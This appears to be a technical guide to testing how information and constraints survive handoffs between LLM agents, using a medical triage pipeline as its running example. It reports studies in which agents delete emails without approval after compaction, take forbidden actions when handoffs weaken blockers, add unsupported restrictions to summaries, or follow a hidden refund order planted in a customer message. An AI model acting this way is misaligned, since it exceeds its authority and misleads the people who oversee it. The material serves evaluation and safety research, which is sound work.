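Running the reader on the original note shows how often it fails when nothing is missing. Zeng skipped this run, so some facts that seem to disappear in the first message may still be there, but in a format the reader handles poorly.

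Suppose that a tester asks about the onset of the headache for 100 patients and gets these invented results.

| Text | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original note | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Collector's report | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator's assessment | 55 | 36 | 9 |

Almost all the loss occurs at the evaluator. The "unknown" answers probably come from an omission or a vague word such as "recent", and the wrong answers probably come from the evaluator changing the fact. With matched pairs, the tester should count a distinction as preserved only if the reader is right about both patients. Otherwise a reader that always answered "yes" would seem to preserve the distinction half the time.

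Searching for keywords takes less computation than using a reader, but it can miss facts that were reworded and count facts whose meaning was lost. Zeng also searched every message for the original wording of each fact. When a strong model had written the messages as lists of keys and values, the search found 8.3 percentage points fewer facts than the reader did, because the model had reworded them. When a weak model had written them, the search found 3 to 5 points more than the reader in three of the five formats. Zeng attributes this to messages that kept the words but lost the relations between them, for example by assigning a name to the wrong role. A search for "warfarin" would similarly accept "stopped warfarin last year" as evidence that a patient takes the drug.

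If the reader gives probabilities instead of single answers, its score also puts a lower limit on the information in the message:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − *L*.

As before, *Y* is the correct level and *M* is the message. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the level before reading the message, and *L* is the reader's average log loss on new cases, which is the mean of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true level. The message contains at least *H*(*Y*) − *L* bits of information about the level. With two equally common levels, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. A reader that always gives 90% to the true level has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the message contains at least 0.85 bits. A reader that gives 90% to one level every time, but is right for only half the patients, has a loss of 1.74 bits. The lower bound is then −0.74 bits, which is uninformative because information can't be negative. This reader's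 failure doesn't show that the information is missing from the message, because another reader might find it.

### Different readers answer different questions

A tester can use a classifier trained on the stage's outputs, a strong language model without that training, or the pipeline's own decider.

| Reader | What a high score shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The outputs for different labels differ in some detectable way | Whether any agent would notice the difference |
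| Strong model | A capable reader can find the fact by reading | Whether this pipeline's decider would find it |
| The pipeline's decider | This decider can recover the fact | Whether it takes the fact into account when it decides |

A trained classifier may succeed by using cues unrelated to medicine. If the evaluator writes longer assessments for level 2 patients, for example, the classifier can learn to predict the level from the assessment's length. The tester must also keep both members of a matched pair, and all runs of one case, on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise cases instead of levels.

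Differences between readers are expected under Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information, which defines information relative to a family of readers. If every reader in the family can at least state how common each level is, the usable information equals *H*(*Y*) − *L* for the best reader, and adding more capable readers can raise it but not lower it. If a strong model extracts 0.8 bits about the level from the assessments and the decider extracts 0.2, the evaluator has kept most of what matters, and a better decider might repair the pipeline. If neither model extracts more than 0.1 bits but a trained classifier extracts 0.6, the assessments differ by level in a way that the models do not recognise without training.

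Testing the decider takes more care than testing the other two. Asking "Does she take warfarin?" draws the decider's attention to the drug, so it may answer correctly and still ignore the drug when it chooses a level. The tester therefore needs to check the decider's decisions as well as its answers.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two can diverge. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, first answered questions on their own. The researchers froze those answers, gave one agent a message from another, and let it revise. On medical exam questions, only the sender had been right in 116 revisions, and only the receiver in another 116.

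| Message to the receiver | Wrong receiver corrected | Right receiver stayed right | Correct after revision, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| Sender's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |

When messages included the sender's reasoning, the receiver accepted good advice about twice as often, but it also abandoned a correct answer in 58% of cases instead of 20%. Overall accuracy rose by less than two points, so it doesn't show either change. A reader test that asked what the sender had answered would presumably miss them too, because messages with and without the reasoning would both score nearly perfectly.

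The receiver's instructions also affect the results. On two of the benchmarks, when Li and colleagues told the receiver to follow a structured procedure for checking messages, it kept more of its correct answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones, whichever kind of message it received. A tester who edits the decider's prompt should therefore repeat the test, even if the messages have not changed. The exact figures would not apply to the triage pipeline, where the decider has no earlier answer to keep or correct.

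### Copying facts through six agents

Earlier work gave the impression that any long chain of language models garbles the information passed along it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Distortion was slower through French, with a more restrictive prompt, or with a lower randomness setting.

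Zeng's study shows that this is not inevitable. A program wrote short briefs about software changes, technical incidents and deliveries, each with twelve facts, such as a task's owner, a deadline, a port number and a forbidden action. The facts were invented, so the reader could not supply them from general knowledge. The first agent received the brief and had to pass it on in full, in one of five formats. Each later agent saw only the previous message and did the same, for six hops in all.

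One set of chains used DeepSeek-v4-flash for every agent, and another used a version of Qwen2.5 with only 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek was also the reader in every test. The table covers the 50 briefs that both models relayed.

| Format | DeepSeek: facts recovered after six hops | Qwen 1.5B: points lost between the first and sixth hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact, name and number | 100.0% | 14.5 |
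| Free prose | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| JSON, a structured format, with six fixed fields | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Lines of key and value | 97.7% | 14.2 |

Across the 100 briefs that DeepSeek relayed, every format kept at least 97.3% of the facts. The small model lost far more. In JSON it kept only 80.0% of the facts at the first hop, compared with 96.2% in prose with the instruction to keep everything. JSON lost much less after that, and by the sixth hop it had kept 75.3% of the facts, compared with 81.7% for the prose. Zeng suggests that a fixed field gives each fact a stable place, so the hard part is filling in the form for the first time. Testers should measure every hop, because the sixth-hop score alone would make JSON's loss look gradual when most of it happened at the first hop.

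Zeng tested whether an error would persist by replacing a task owner's name with a false one after the third hop in chains of the small model. The false name remained after the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the true name survived about as often in chains without the change. Zeng detected no damage to the other eleven facts, although a loss of up to 13 points remains possible for free prose. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no agent could have corrected the false one from the message. An unfounded "probably migraine" would plausibly survive just as well. A false blood pressure that contradicted the other findings might not, but Zeng did not test errors of that kind.

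The DeepSeek figures don't show that a strong model makes the triage pipeline safe. Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete handoff, so any omission was a failure. The evaluator in Fernandez's pipeline has to write an assessment, which requires leaving things out. It also has to choose words that express a judgment, such as "severe" or "may", so it can change the meaning in more ways than an agent copying a port number can.

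In one of Zeng's variants, each DeepSeek agent first had to evaluate the handoff by saying which item was most time-critical and why. This made messages 24% to 53% longer, while recall after six hops stayed within 1.8 points of the original result. But a program deleted the analysis before passing the message on, so no agent had to rely on it, whereas the triage decider receives the analysis and not the facts.

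Zeng draws the same boundary, and attributes the collapses in other studies to weak models or to stages that transform content. In the most striking case, which Zeng cites from Ao and colleagues, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. DeepSeek may also read its own messages unusually well, but the keyword search, which uses no model, found the same broad pattern, as did a partial repeat with a different strong model. For triage, a good score for the collector, which mostly copies, is weak evidence of how well the evaluator will do.

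### Accurate reports that lose the answer

Some messages fail even though every agent does its job perfectly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a product that comes with one of two connectors. One agent knows which connector the customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Both types are equally common, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order matches the delivery. The reports are the same whatever the connectors are, so exchanging them doesn't help the agents determine whether the two match. If the agents exchanged the connector types instead, they could determine this with certainty.

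The paper calls this a failure of *sufficiency*: the kind of message is unable to carry what the decision needs. To measure it, let *U* be all the agents' private evidence, *S* the information they share, and *P*\* the probabilities they would report if they reasoned perfectly. The *reporting loss* is

Δ = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*\*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*\*).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer after reading the reports, and the second is the uncertainty after reading all the evidence. For the connectors, the first is one bit and the second is zero, so the two reports, though accurate, lose all the information the evidence gives about the answer.

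Probabilities are not always a bad message, though. Suppose that three sensors are each right 70% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. If all three indicate a fault, each agent reports odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 27, or a 93% chance of a fault, which is exactly what someone who saw all three readings would conclude. If the *n* agents also share some evidence, every report includes it, and the correct rule subtracts the repeats:

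logit *P*(fault) = Σ logit *P*ᵢ − (*n* − 1) logit *P*(fault | *S*),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The rule works when the private observations are independent of one another once the true state is known. The connectors break this condition, because if the order matches, one connector determines the other.

Chu and Shen tested a larger version in which the connector had to match and the product's capacity and temperature rating had to meet the customer's requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for all three models. Forwarding the specifications instead gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better reasoning by the agents could not have brought them to 60. In another task, they varied the reporting loss across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty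 for exchanging probabilities stayed within about 0.03 bits of the formula's prediction. The smaller Qwen model deviated more because it got some probabilities wrong and misread some evidence.

A similar problem could arise in medicine if agents sent one another risk scores instead of findings. Suppose one agent knows only which medicine a patient takes, and another knows only which new one a doctor plans to prescribe. Each could report an accurate probability of a dangerous interaction, but the two probabilities might not show whether these two medicines interact. A reader test in which the next agent had to name the medicines could reveal that this information was missing.

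#### Choosing what to send

Even when a message format can carry every relevant fact, the sender must choose the right ones to include. Chu and Shen call this requirement *selection* and tested it with a manual of 16 or 64 error codes. One agent had the manual, another knew which code mattered, and the agents could deliver only 64 tokens (word pieces) to their recipients. When a program sent as many entries as would fit, without knowing which code was needed, the receiving agent was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the receiving agent could name the code first, both Qwen models scored 100 out of 100. Asking first did not help when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit into the message.

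When the models chose what to send, they sent fewer entries than would fit. The entry that mattered reached the reader in 10 cases with the smaller Qwen model and 19 with the larger, compared with 29 with the simple program.

Length limits caused a related failure in the product task. When the agents took turns to speak, the first was allowed 21 tokens and told to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit in 19. With the larger Qwen model, the customer's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 discussions, and the final answer was wrong in seven. An evaluator told to "summarise in two sentences" could omit the warfarin in the same way, even though there was room for it.

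#### Using what arrives

The remaining requirement, *utilization*, is that the recipient uses the message correctly. For a manual with 1,024 entries, the compact code fitted the complete table into 256 tokens. The larger Qwen model received the whole table and the code it needed, yet answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When the researchers repeated the test with identical prompts but raised the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the model got all 25 right. Three errors are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, but the second run shows that the message contained the information needed to answer every question. The description of any reader test should therefore include the reasoning limit as well as the model's name.

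Chu and Shen separated the causes of errors by checking which facts had reached the final reader and, for comparison, giving the same model all the evidence. In the product discussions, the two Qwen models made 17 errors. Each time, the messages lacked a relevant fact, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. These errors therefore came from selection. If a model had failed even with every fact, the problem would have been utilization.

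An agent's confidence in its decision is no evidence that it received the facts it needed. The smaller Qwen model made 18 errors in the protocols where agents took turns discussing the manual. In all 18, the relevant code never reached the reader, yet the reader gave a probability of 0 or 1 in 17 of them. An agent that never learns about the warfarin may be equally confident in its decision.

### Agents that exchange hidden states

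When agents exchange hidden states or caches instead of text, a tester cannot read the message or hand it to an ordinary reader. The usual substitute is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact or label from a model's internal values. The tester runs the sender on many cases with known answers, saves the states it would send, trains the probe on some cases and tests it on the others. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, recommend comparing the probe's result with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. They also recommend treating the probe's result as a lower limit on the information present, for the same reason as with text.

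Probes can find distinctions that never appear in a model's output. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied guard models, which read a record of an agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe. They used pairs of records with the same messages and final action, but in the unsafe record, the description of the tool the agent used was missing some information. The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, while a simple probe of their hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never used, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance, so it was not just detecting a deletion.

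Other studies report the same gap within single models. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model was right every time on a test of sentence structure, while the model's own answers were right 79.2% of the time. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly. None of these experiments involved messages between agents, but they show why detecting the warfarin in a cache with a probe would not prove that the decider uses it.

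A model can leave information unused for several reasons. It may compute a fact in a form that its later layers do not use, or carry the fact almost to the output and then choose badly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always ranks the first option highest, so its choice does not depend on the correct answer, even though the second option's score identifies that answer exactly.

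A probe also does not identify which of a model's internal numbers drive its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features a truth probe relied on most with those whose removal changed the model's answers, and found that the two sets can differ. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from parts of the last layer that no longer affected the answer, while changing some parts of the middle layers altered the answer even though probes could read little from them.

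#### Swapping the message

To find out whether the receiver uses a hidden message, a tester has to change the message and see whether the answer changes. The most informative substitute is a message the same sender produced for a different case, because it has the right form but the wrong content. Zhang and Emu compared the correct message with such a substitute and with no message. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B was one percentage point less accurate with the correct message than with no message. This small difference combined two larger, opposing effects. Receiving a message from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the correct message raised accuracy by 5.17 points, which recovered most of the loss.

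*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov et al., 2026) tested models that revise a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers split the two facts needed for a science question between two agents. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the correct hidden message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message from another question, so a wrong message was much worse than none. The message's content also steered the answer. In a simpler task, when the researchers changed the sender's fact, the receiver gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9% of cases.

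Cheng and colleagues applied the same kind of swap to three published systems. They used their four-option questions about made-up facts that only the sender could see. Each percentage comes from 1,500 answers by Qwen3-8B.

| System | What the sender passes on | Correct cache | Cache from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Its full cache | 100.0% | 11.1% |
| KVComm | The cache from 11 of 36 layers | 31.6% | 22.6% |
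| C2C | A cache converted for a different model | 23.0% | 22.7% |

With LatentMAS, the substitute did worse than guessing because the receiver often gave the other example's answer. The tested version of C2C showed no detectable transfer of the sender's facts, although replacing its cache with zeros lowered accuracy to about 6%. A tester who compared only the real cache with a zeroed one would have wrongly concluded that C2C was delivering the facts.

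This experiment is in effect a reader test for caches, with a copy of the receiving model as the reader. It works only if the receiver cannot answer without the cache. When Cheng and colleagues used standard benchmark questions, swapping the cache changed the Qwen models' accuracy by less than 2.8 points, because the receiver could answer from the question alone. In triage, a tester should put the decisive fact only in the note that the sender reads.

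#### What access an evaluator needs

All these tests require more access than reading text does, and outside evaluators may not have it.

| What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can test |
|---|---|
| Read the written handoffs | Whether another model or a trained classifier can recover a fact |
| Run the decider on chosen messages | What this decider recovers and how it decides |
| Read the hidden states | Whether a probe can recover a fact |
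| Replace the hidden states before they reach the receiver | Whether the receiver uses the fact |

Liu notes in a survey that passing hidden states directly requires access to the internals of both models, which is routine for open models that developers run themselves. Zeng points out that text is the only interface a designer can specify in pipelines that combine models from several companies. An evaluator who can see only a hidden-state system's final answers cannot run any of the tests in the last two rows, and may have no written handoffs to read either.

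Testers also need enough detail to repeat the test. Liu recommends reporting the exact version of each model, the layers and point in processing the states come from, their dimensions and numerical precision, and their positions in the cache. Two models can produce states of the same size that mean different things, so a probe trained on one version may fail on the next. Liu suggests that systems needing an audit trail send a short written message along with the hidden one, but checking the written message does not replace testing the cache. The survey cites evidence that a check of the text alone can miss tampering with the cache.

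## Finding which stage causes a failure

A reader test can show that the evaluator lost the detail that a headache began suddenly, but not that this loss caused the patient to be assigned level 3. To find out, a tester has to restore the detail, rerun the decider and see whether the level changes.

### Losses that change nothing

Important information often disappears without causing a failure. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent reviewed an email inbox and suggested deletions, with an instruction not to act until the user told it to. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary, a step called *compaction*, and the agent continued from the summary. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those 75 sessions and deleted nothing in the other 47. It also deleted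 emails without approval in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

Restating the instruction after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction during compaction therefore explains many of the deletions but not all, since some agents deleted emails even after reading the instruction again.

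The link between a summary dropping a constraint and an agent violating it is less clear in real coding conversations. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) followed 269 constraints on what an agent should do. Among those that came up again after a summary, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (*p* = 0.28). Another 24 dropped constraints never came up again.

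Agents can also look up what a summary lost. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), agents worked with apps that stored their own data and took extra steps after compaction, apparently to reconstruct what was missing. Only a few of the summaries did severe harm. The triage decider has nowhere to look up what is missing, so it is less likely to recover from a loss.

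Finding the step that caused a failure requires a rerun, because reading the trace can be misleading. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden order to issue a refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund looks responsible, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Human labels for the decisive step are also an unreliable standard. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a study in which always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets, but barely better than chance on failures whose decisive step a rerun could confirm.

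### Replacing one handoff

*CausalFlow* (2026) defines the basic test. The tester replaces one step of a failed run, reruns every later step, and checks whether the failure becomes a success. For the evaluator in the triage pipeline, the procedure is:

1. Start from the saved record of each case.
2. Run the decider several times on the unchanged assessment.
3. Change only the assessment, and run the decider the same number of times.
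4. Compare the two sets of answers for each patient before adding up the results over patients.

To test the collector, the tester would replace its report and rerun both the evaluator and the decider.

| Version of the assessment | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Passthrough: the collector's report, unchanged | Whether the evaluator's rewriting as a whole changed the level |
| Repaired: "full strength within a minute" replaces "recent" | Whether the failure depended on this loss |
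| Damaged: "recent" replaces the onset in a good assessment | Whether this loss alone is enough to cause a failure |
| Placebo: an edit of similar length that changes nothing relevant | Whether any edit would change the level |

Suppose the decider puts the woman in Note A at level 2 in one run out of ten with the original assessment, one in ten with the placebo, and nine in ten with the repaired version. Then the vague onset caused most of the errors. If the decider also chose level 2 in only one run out of ten with the repaired version, the tester should look at the decider or the other missing facts.

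When a pipeline has two faults, repairing a stage and damaging it can lead to different conclusions about whether it caused the failure. Suppose the decider will choose level 2 if it sees either the sudden onset or the warfarin, but the collector omits the warfarin and the evaluator describes the onset vaguely. Each stage looks fully responsible when tested by repair, because correcting either loss restores level 2. But introducing either loss alone into an intact assessment doesn't change the decision, which makes both stages look harmless.

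Shah divides the responsibility with the *Shapley value*, which averages each fault's effect over every order in which the faults could occur. In this example, each stage receives half. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models. On one with a known fault of this kind, it estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. With two suspected faults, a tester can simply run all four combinations of repaired and unrepaired.

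A well-chosen repair also separates causes that usually occur together. An agent that fails after compaction may have failed because its context was shorter or because it lost its rules. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents received the full context, a summary that kept the limits on their authority, or a summary that omitted them. No model lost control with the full context or the summary that kept the limits, but every model did so substantially more often when the summary omitted them.

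A tester can replace part of a message in the same way. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents passed on a numerical opinion and a written reason. Removing the reason reduced the drift in later judgments from 0.097 to 0.021, while removing the numbers reduced it only to 0.067. The reason therefore accounted for most of the influence, though possibly because it restated the opinion in words. The first agent, which received no message, showed no detectable difference in its answers between versions, which suggests that the edits had no unintended effects. In triage, a tester could delete "probably migraine" and leave the findings alone.

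A decider that can see the original note may ignore a repair. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models produce an intermediate structure, such as answers to a list of sub-questions about a claim, before giving a verdict. The claim stayed visible throughout. On the fact-checking task, the verdict matched the model's own sub-answers 72% of the time on average. After the researchers edited the sub-answers and the model gave a new verdict, the verdicts matched the sub-answers both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. The models could judge 82% of the claims correctly without any sub-questions, so they had another way to reach a verdict.

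Somov and colleagues also found that damaging a correct structure generally changed the answer more reliably than correcting a wrong one. So if a decider can see the note and repairing the assessment does not change its answer, the tester can't conclude that the original loss was harmless.

### Holding everything else fixed

A rerun supports a conclusion about one handoff only if nothing else changed, and a tester can check this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task with tools, then restored each state and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time.

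The differences arose because the saved state omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. The final scores had been the same throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. A tester should therefore compare an unedited rerun with the original run as well as with other reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish this agreement rate whenever they claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour.

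The triage pipeline has no tools, so its state is mostly text, but its models can still answer differently from run to run. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, repeated four-run tests on 52 summaries with the same random seeds. Only 37 summaries produced the same number of requests for confirmation both times. The totals hardly changed (125 and 126 out of 148 runs for one group of summaries), so repeated runs over many cases can be informative even when single cases are not.

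Replacing an early step's output also makes the result harder to interpret, because every later step must run again. If a tester reruns the collector and the patient moves to level 2, the collector may have written a better report, or the evaluator may have happened to mention the onset this time. Shah's solution is to find the *latest* step at which rerunning the model still clearly changes the outcome. If rerunning only the evaluator on the old report moves the patient to level 2 as often as rerunning both stages, the test gives no evidence that the collector caused the failure.

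### How weakened instructions lead to forbidden actions

Sun and colleagues used replay to study handoffs that turn "must" into "maybe". Each task is an office request with a *blocker*, an unmet condition that forbids some action. They describe a blocker with four fields: the order to stop, the unmet condition, the person or body that can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. For the woman in Note A, the fields could be "do not send her to the waiting room", "no doctor has seen her", "the doctor on duty" and "keep her under observation".

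A reviewer with the complete record identifies the blocker, another model call writes the handoff, and an *executor* chooses an action without seeing the complete policy. The main experiment has 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer was right in every episode, so a failure to spot the blocker cannot explain what went wrong later. Sun and colleagues call a blocker "deactivated" when the handoff omits it or no longer makes the action depend on resolving it. These are seven of the fourteen conditions:

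| What the handoff does | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the blocker forward directly (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Shortens the record but keeps its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cites an earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fits the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to handle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
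| Compresses the record through several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Damage to the handoff is a poor predictor of forbidden actions. Repeated compression deactivated the most blockers but led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. Perhaps the executor is more likely to proceed when told that somebody else will deal with the approval than when the message barely mentions it.

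To see how often damage stays hidden, a tester needs to record for each episode both whether the handoff was damaged and whether a forbidden action followed. Sun and colleagues publish these rates separately, but the joint counts can be worked out for a panel of five compression procedures with 48 episodes each, because two of the procedures led to no forbidden actions and the other three damaged every handoff.

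| | Acceptable action | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker preserved in the handoff | 84 | 0 |
| Blocker deactivated | 52 | 104 |

A test of final actions would pass 136 of the 240 episodes, including 52 in which the handoff message was damaged. In no episode did the executor take a forbidden action after receiving an intact message, which would have pointed to the executor as the cause of the failure.

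The researchers then replayed 64 handoffs, only three of which had preserved the blocker. They changed either the handoff or what the executor was told, and ran each version through two executor configurations, for 128 runs per version.

| Change before the rerun | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore everything except the order to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
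| Restore everything except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0% |
| Restore everything except the permitted alternative | 91.4% | 0% |
| Keep the handoff, but prompt the executor to check for authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Keep the handoff, but strictly require authorization | 85.9% | 0% |

Restoring the fields and checking authorization each prevented nearly all the forbidden actions, but only restoring the fields repaired the handoffs. With the authorization check, 61 of the 64 handoffs were as damaged as before, so another agent that read them without the check would still be at risk. A tester who saw only that forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% could easily conclude that the handoffs had been fixed.

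The full repair changed the handoff's description of the blocker and also replaced its recommended action with a safe one. The executor might simply have followed the new recommendation. However, the version without the permitted alternative kept the old recommendation and still led to no forbidden actions, so the new recommendation was not necessary to prevent them.

In another experiment, with newly written handoffs, adding only the order to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%. Adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%, so extra text about the blocker was not enough, and the executor mainly needed the order to stop.

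These percentages do not estimate how often real handoffs fail. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose most of the conditions because they might weaken a constraint. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone, so part of the link between weak wording and forbidden actions comes from these instructions. Results also differed greatly between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4-Pro in thinking mode did so in 58.3% of episodes.

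### Detecting a fault and recovering from it

An executor that notices a missing approval can stay safe by not acting, but a triage decider that notices a gap in an assessment still has to choose a level, so detecting the gap is not enough. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) measured detection and recovery separately in a pipeline that made a decision, audited it and then escalated the case. The 60 cases came from consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. Each case appeared in four versions: with clean evidence, with detail lost through compression, with required evidence removed, and with conflicting evidence added.

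This made 720 calls to one model, GLM-5.2, of which 713 produced usable records. A program checked whether each output had the required format.

| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Success at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 42–52% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Parts removed | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% |

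When the evidence was damaged, more outputs were valid but none were successful. All 141 valid audits of damaged evidence detected the damage, but none of the 112 valid escalations recovered from it. In six of those audits, the model also recorded that the audit had given false assurance, so detection did not always lead to a suitable warning.

The rise in valid formatting is less surprising given that more than half of the outputs failed or nearly failed the format check even with clean evidence. Perhaps compressed evidence gave the model less to fit into the required format. For cases with parts removed, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance at any stage.

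The success scores need more caution because no person checked the decisions. An output counted as successful if it had a valid format and the model judged it valid. The model judged all 85 correctly formatted outputs valid when the evidence was clean, and none of the 385 when it was damaged. This split suggests that the model was detecting damaged evidence rather than grading the quality of its decisions. If so, zero success and perfect detection may be largely the same result, because a model that correctly labels the evidence inadequate passes the detection test and fails the success test.

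Zero recovery is also hard to interpret. Rahman did not test whether retrieving more evidence or asking a person would help. If the escalation stage saw only the damaged evidence, it could not restore facts that the researcher had removed, just as the triage decider cannot deduce the warfarin. Deferring the decision might have been the best available response, but the study did not measure the quality of deferrals.

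A fairer test gives the agent a way to get the missing facts and checks whether the agent uses it. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of tasks, and both tasks in a pair have the same request and tools. The requested action is forbidden in one task and allowed in the other. For example, a payment may exceed the authorization limit in one task but be allowed under a higher limit in the other. The researchers hide the decisive facts from the ordinary tools, then run the same task with and without an extra tool that returns those facts on request.

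An agent gets credit for recovery only if it asks for the facts in both tasks, refrains from the forbidden action and completes the allowed one, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. The extra tool reduced unsafe actions in all ten models, but some agents did not ask for the facts, and those that got them did not always act correctly. A triage version would give the decider the same vague assessment for two patients whose headaches had different onsets and let it ask when each headache reached full strength.

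Recovery rates also depend on which runs a researcher examines. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contained only failures, it would have excluded most runs with a successful recovery. A more useful finding is that evidence against the error had already appeared in 72% of the failed runs. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, but without replay, nobody knows how many would have succeeded if one had.

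### Unsupported rules in ordinary summaries

Handoffs can add false rules as well as weaken true ones. Chu measured how often this happens when models summarise their own work without pressure to distort it. Small open models performed synthetic office and coding tasks in which a ledger recorded what they were allowed to do. Partway through each task, the model wrote a summary, and a new instance continued from that summary alone.

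On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b contained an unsupported restriction, such as a claim that publishing a document needed approval when it did not. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. A case counted only if two Claude agents agreed on it, and they read only summaries that a program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. An author who checked 60 cases agreed only moderately with the agents and found more unsupported rules than they did. For larger models, the rate of unsupported restrictions was 1.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 1.7% for Qwen3-235B and 0.3% for Kimi K2.6.

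To test whether the false sentences affected the new instance's behavior, Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and ran the new instance four times per version. Chu replaced each false sentence with neutral filler of similar length in one version and edited other sentences in a control version. Chu measured whether the instance requested confirmation in the tests of restrictions, and whether it took an unauthorized action in the tests of approvals.

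| False rule and set of tasks | Original summary | False sentence replaced | Control edit | *p*, original against replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | 251 of 256 | < 0.001 |
| Restriction, planned test on new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 126 of 148 | 0.58 |
| Restriction, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 123 of 156 | 0.027 |
| Restriction, later check | 118 of 136 | 107 of 136 | 119 of 136 | 0.11 |
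| Approval, two sets pooled | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 25 of 120 | 0.002 |
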